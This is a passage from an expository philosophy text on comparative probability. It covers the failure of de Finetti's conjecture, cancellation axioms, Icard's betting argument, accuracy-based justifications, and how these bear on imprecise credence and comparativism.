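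Polarization is one such stronger rule. If a conclusion follows from the assumption that a new event splits some other event into equally likely halves, the rule lets us drop the assumption and keep the conclusion. Ibeling and colleagues show that adding this rule and de Finetti's additivity axiom to a few basic principles yields every valid statement.

They also show that a finite list of simple axioms suffices if the language can express sums of probabilities. Checking whether statements are consistent stays in the same complexity class, so they suggest that leaving out addition may be an artificial restriction. Cancellation already involves some arithmetic, since it compares numbers of true events. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses a variant of Scott's axioms in his own theory of belief revision. He similarly describes this theory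 as less qualitative than the usual ones, because its combinatorial patterns can be seen as implicitly encoding probabilistic constraints.

Delgrande and colleagues give a logic that has a form of addition but no numerals. It compares finite sequences of events instead of single events, and one sequence ranks at least as high as another if the probabilities of its events add up to at least as much. The sequence d, d can then stand for 2d, and the logic needs only finitely many axiom schemes.

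## What the example shows about comparative and imprecise credence

Many philosophers hold that a person's comparisons are more basic than her credences, her degrees of belief expressed as numbers. On this view, a number such as 0.7 only summarizes many judgements like being more confident of rain than of snow. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, lists John Maynard Keynes, de Finetti and the engineer Terrence Fine among those who thought comparisons more fundamental. De Finetti's conjecture would have explained where credences come from, since the comparisons of anyone who obeyed his axioms would have matched some probability function. Its failure is awkward for this view, because if comparisons are basic and de Finetti's axioms are the only rational constraints on them, a person can be fully rational and have no credences.

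Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to show that rationality also requires cancellation. In *Theories of Probability* (1973), Fine denied that the stronger axioms have a rational basis. One reason to agree with him is that an ordinary person might accept each of de Finetti's axioms on hearing it, but to apply cancellation she would have to count how often every outcome occurs in two lists of any length. Snow points out that Scott never explained why a believer should want to do that. Eva finds that there is still little consensus about which systems of comparisons are rational.

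### Four swaps that change nothing

*Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (Icard 2016) answers Fine with an argument about bets. In its World Cup version of the example, each outcome is a win by one of five teams, here called a, b, c, d and e. A ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a person with the five-outcome ranking holds tickets on ac, ad, cd and be.

She thinks d is more likely than ac, so she pays a cent to swap her ticket on ac for one on d. For the same reason, she pays a cent to swap ad for bc, and another to swap cd for ae. The three tickets she gave up would have paid a total of $2 if a, c or d won and nothing otherwise. The three she now holds pay a total of $1 whoever wins. These swaps were good for her only if acd is less likely than not. But she also thinks acd is more likely than its complement, be, so she pays a fourth cent to swap be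 for acd. Her four new tickets pay the same total as her four old ones whoever wins, so she has lost four cents overall.

Nobody could do this to her with fewer than four swaps, because de Finetti's axioms already guarantee cancellation for shorter lists.

The argument needs three assumptions about how comparisons guide choices:

1. If she thinks X at least as likely as Y, she is willing to swap a ticket on Y for a ticket on X with the same prize.
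2. If she thinks X strictly likelier, she will pay some positive amount for the swap, however small.
3. If she is willing to make each of several swaps separately, she is willing to make all of them together.

Icard's theorem is that a person is systematically open to such losses exactly when her comparisons rule out representation by a probability function or a set of them. If some probability function agrees with her comparisons, every swap she pays for has a positive expected gain under that function, provided the fees are small enough. The swaps together then have a positive expected gain too, so they cannot produce a loss in every outcome. Conversely, if her comparisons rule out such a representation, Scott's theorem gives two lists of events that cancel, and she pays to exchange one for the other.

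The second assumption is open to some doubt. A person might use her strict comparisons only to break ties, preferring the ticket on d when the swap is free but refusing to pay anything for it. She would then end up where she began without losing anything. Snow describes a similar case without fees, in which someone must choose one event from each of several pairs and tries to get as many true events as possible. With the five-outcome ranking she chooses d, bc, ae and acd, and expects more of them to be true than of the four she rejected, although the two groups are certain to contain the same number of true events. Snow calls this a badly managed task but adds that "No canon of rational belief has been violated". He thinks rationality cannot require every ordering to be representable, because a mechanical rule translates some orderings that violate additivity into representable ones and back.

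Most of the disagreement with Fine is about the third assumption. After the first swap, the person's tickets pay $3 if d wins and $1 otherwise. She might say that she prefers d to ac when she has no other tickets, but does not want a third dollar to depend on d. If she had credences and valued every dollar equally, the assumption would follow, since expected gains add up. But she has no credences, and assuming that her preferences add up in the same way comes close to assuming what the argument is meant to prove.

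This reply is weaker than it looks, because de Finetti's additivity is already a principle about combinations. It means that holding a ticket on Z makes no difference to a choice between tickets on X and Y, as long as Z is disjoint from both. The third assumption extends this to overlapping tickets, which can pay twice on the same outcome, but it is hard to see why that should matter when each prize is a dollar.

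Letting two coin tosses decide which one of her four tickets counts also prevents double payments. She can then win at most $1, and the swaps leave her chance of a prize unchanged whichever team wins the cup. To escape the argument, she would have to let her choice between d and ac depend on tickets that are void whenever that choice matters. Someone who accepts additivity for de Finetti's reasons has little ground for doing that. Fine's denial therefore seems too strong, at least for a person who acts on her comparisons.

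Snow also has an argument that involves no choices. When people compare two events, he says, they trade one advantage against another. Someone who thinks ae likelier than cd can be understood as thinking that a exceeds the impossible event ∅ by more than cd exceeds e. Applied to the four comparisons, this gives:

- ae ≻ cd: the gap between a and ∅ is larger than the gap between cd and e.
- acd ≻ be: the gap between cd and e is larger than the gap between b and a.
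- bc ≻ ad: the gap between b and a is larger than the gap between d and c.
- d ≻ ac: the gap between d and c is larger than the gap between a and ∅.

The gap between a and ∅ would have to be larger than itself. Fine could reply that a person who ranks events need not have opinions about the gaps between them. But that person would have to explain how she weighs one advantage against another without such opinions.

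### Accuracy

Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy tried to base a justification on the aim of having accurate opinions. Their *Towards an Epistemic Foundation for Comparative Confidence* (2014), which Fitelson presented at the London School of Economics, adapts an argument the philosopher James Joyce made about credences. On their account, a ranking is irrational if another ranking dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as accurate whatever happens and more accurate in some cases.

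Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, set out the penalties that Fitelson and McCarthy use:

| What is true | Penalty for X ≻ Y | Penalty for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only X | 0 | 1 |
| Only Y | 2 | 1 |

The inaccuracy of a ranking is the sum of its penalties over all pairs of events. The 2 in the table ensures that no comparison has a lower expected penalty than the one that matches the probabilities. The expected penalty for X ≻ Y is twice the probability that only Y is true, and the expected penalty for Y ≻ X is twice the probability that only X is true. The expected penalty for a tie is the sum of those two probabilities. So if X is more probable than Y, X ≻ Y has the lowest expected penalty. If X and Y are equally probable, all three judgements have the same expected penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's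 *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011, revised 2023) wrongly describes the tie as strictly best in that case.

Fitelson and McCarthy derived only a weak form of additivity. If Y is part of X and X ≻ Y, then adding the same disjoint event to both must preserve the strict comparison. A Dempster–Shafer belief function can represent any total and transitive ranking that obeys this rule and never ranks an event below one of its parts. Such a function can give weight to "b or c" as a whole without dividing it between b and c.

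In the three-door game, for example, let a have weight 0.3, b 0.2 and c 0.1, and let bc as a whole have the remaining 0.4. The degree of belief in an event is the total weight assigned to it and to the events within it. So a (0.3) ranks above b (0.2), but ac (0.4) ranks below bc (0.7). De Finetti's additivity axiom forbids this combination, but Raidl and Spohn report that avoiding dominance does not require the axiom.

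Fitelson and McCarthy also proved that no ranking dominates one that agrees with a probability function, provided that the function gives every possible outcome a positive probability. This result does not cover the five-outcome ranking, but a short calculation shows that their test does not exclude that ranking. The probabilities 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24 almost agree with it. They reverse none of its comparisons, so under them each comparison has the lowest possible expected penalty. Every outcome has a positive probability, so a ranking that dominated this one would have a lower expected total penalty, which is impossible.

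The total penalty for the four troublesome comparisons is 4 if a, c or d happens and 2 if b or e happens, the same as it would be for four ties. Accuracy measured this way therefore gives no reason to prefer the ties.

Raidl and Spohn object that the penalties favour probability from the start, because Fitelson and McCarthy chose them by calculating expectations with a probability function. They propose a measure that also rewards correct comparisons, and show that it supports Spohn's ranking theory, a rival account of degrees of belief. They conclude that accuracy alone cannot decide between such accounts. The five-outcome ranking also shows that even a measure that favours probability does not establish cancellation, which only the argument about choices does.

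### Why a set of probabilities does not help

Defenders of imprecise credence model a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern describe the set as roughly all the functions compatible with the person's evidence. She thinks X at least as likely as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as much probability as Y. If some functions favour X and others favour Y, she does not rank the two.

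Neither a single probability function nor a set of them fits the five-outcome ranking. Every function in the set would have to almost agree with the ranking, and any function that almost agrees with it makes all four basic comparisons ties. The set would therefore represent the person as regarding d and ac as equally likely, but she thinks d is strictly more likely.

If a set of probability functions represents a total ordering, so does a single probability function. For each strict comparison, we can choose a function in the set that makes it strict, and then average the chosen functions. The average preserves every tie, because all the functions agree on it. It also preserves every strict comparison, because none of the functions reverses it and at least one makes it strict. The counterexample is therefore not a direct argument for imprecise credence, which can accommodate a person who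 lacks some opinions but not one whose strict opinions conflict.

### Leaving comparisons open

There are separate reasons for leaving some events unranked. Konek says he is neither more nor less confident that copper will cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than that nickel will cost over £3, and he isn't equally confident of both. He has no opinion about how the two compare. Some philosophers add that he should have none if his evidence is too limited to support one.

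Eva and Stern illustrate this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has a black side and a grey side and a completely unknown bias. The evidence supports judging heads and tails equally likely, but it doesn't support any comparison of black with grey. A single probability function that treats black and grey alike gives all four results a probability of 1/2, which hides this difference. A set of probability functions can keep heads at 1/2 while letting black take every value from 0 to 1.

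Thin evidence might leave open the four comparisons behind the counterexample, since the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 make each one an exact tie. Suppose the person withdraws her judgement that acd is likelier than be, leaves that pair unranked, and keeps the other 495 comparisons. She now violates totality but none of de Finetti's other axioms. The weights 0.9, 2, 4.9, 5.9 and 10 agree with every comparison she still makes, so Icard's swaps no longer expose her to a certain loss.

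Yet no set of probabilities represents her opinions. Konek credits Ríos Insua (1992) and Alon and Lehrer (2014) with the conditions for such a set to exist. Every event must be at least as likely as itself, non-triviality and non-negativity must hold, and the ordering must satisfy generalised finite cancellation. This last condition concerns two lists of events that contain every outcome equally often:

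- X₁, …, Xₙ, followed by k copies of A
- Y₁, …, Yₙ, followed by k copies of B

If each Xᵢ is at least as likely as Yᵢ, then B must be at least as likely as A. The two lists have the same total probability, so B's probability must exceed A's by as much as the Xs' total exceeds the Ys' total.

For the first list, take d, bc and ae, followed by one copy of acd. For the second, take ac, ad and cd, followed by one copy of be. The person's three remaining judgements favour the first list, so she must hold be ≽ acd, and because those judgements are strict, she must hold be ≻ acd. She cannot leave the pair unranked, and once she ranks it correctly, her ordering is total again and a single probability function fits it.

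To keep that pair open, she has to give up another of the four basic comparisons too. Suppose she also stops ranking d against ac, and does the same for the three pairs that come from adding b, e or both to each side. Two sets of weights for a to e then represent her opinions exactly:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.9 | 2 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Second function | 1.1 | 2 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 10 |

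When each function is divided by its total, the first gives d a higher probability than ac, and acd a lower probability than be. The second reverses both comparisons. The two functions disagree about five pairs of events and agree about the other 491. Together they form a genuine case of imprecise credence that is very close to the original ranking.

The person who withdrew only one judgement avoids conflict with probability but does not draw every consequence of her other judgements. Konek cites Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2016) for the result that representation by a set of probability functions requires more than this weaker kind of agreement with a single one. It is less clear whether rationality requires more. She would pay three cents to exchange two tickets on acd for a certain dollar, yet she has no view on whether acd is likelier than its complement. This is odd, but it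 does not expose her to a sure loss. The argument from swaps supports a ban on conflicting judgements, but a duty to form every judgement that follows from the others needs a separate defence.

### Whether credences reduce to comparisons

Comparativists hold that a person has the credences she does because of the comparisons she makes. Konek distinguishes versions based on measurement, on decision-making and on his own "epistemic interpretivism". All three use representation theorems to derive credences from comparisons. The counterexample shows that de Finetti's axioms are too weak to prove such a theorem, but it does not refute any of the three versions. A comparativist can treat cancellation as a condition for having precise credences and leave open whether rationality also requires it. She can then agree with Fine that the person with the five-outcome ranking is rational, while holding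 that this person has no precise credences.

A comparativist might prefer to assign credences that almost agree with the ranking. But d and ac would then both have credence 1/4, even though the person is more confident of d. Eva discusses a similar view on which someone can have credence 1 in a claim and still be less confident of it than of a logical truth. He points out that credence is then no longer a straightforward numerical measure of confidence. That would be a serious drawback for a comparativist, who wants the numbers to reflect the comparisons.

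Other philosophers doubt that comparisons contain enough information even when a probability function agrees with them. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three doors give the same ranking of events as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but door a is twice as likely as b on the first assignment and three and a half times as likely on the second. Comparativists such as Orri Stefánsson have to explain such differences in terms of comparisons or deny that they are real. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott starts from preferences as well as comparative confidence. He proves that under certain conditions the resulting probabilities contain more meaningful information than the confidence ordering.

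Preferences among the World Cup bets can add something to a ranking of events. The choice between two tickets on acd and a certain dollar is not a comparison of two events, so it does not appear in the ranking of the 32. Yet it tests whether the person considers acd less likely than not, which is where their judgements conflict. Cancellation follows if a theory starts from preferences among combinations of bets and requires them to be consistent, but a theory that starts only from rankings of events needs cancellation as a further assumption or a separate argument for it.
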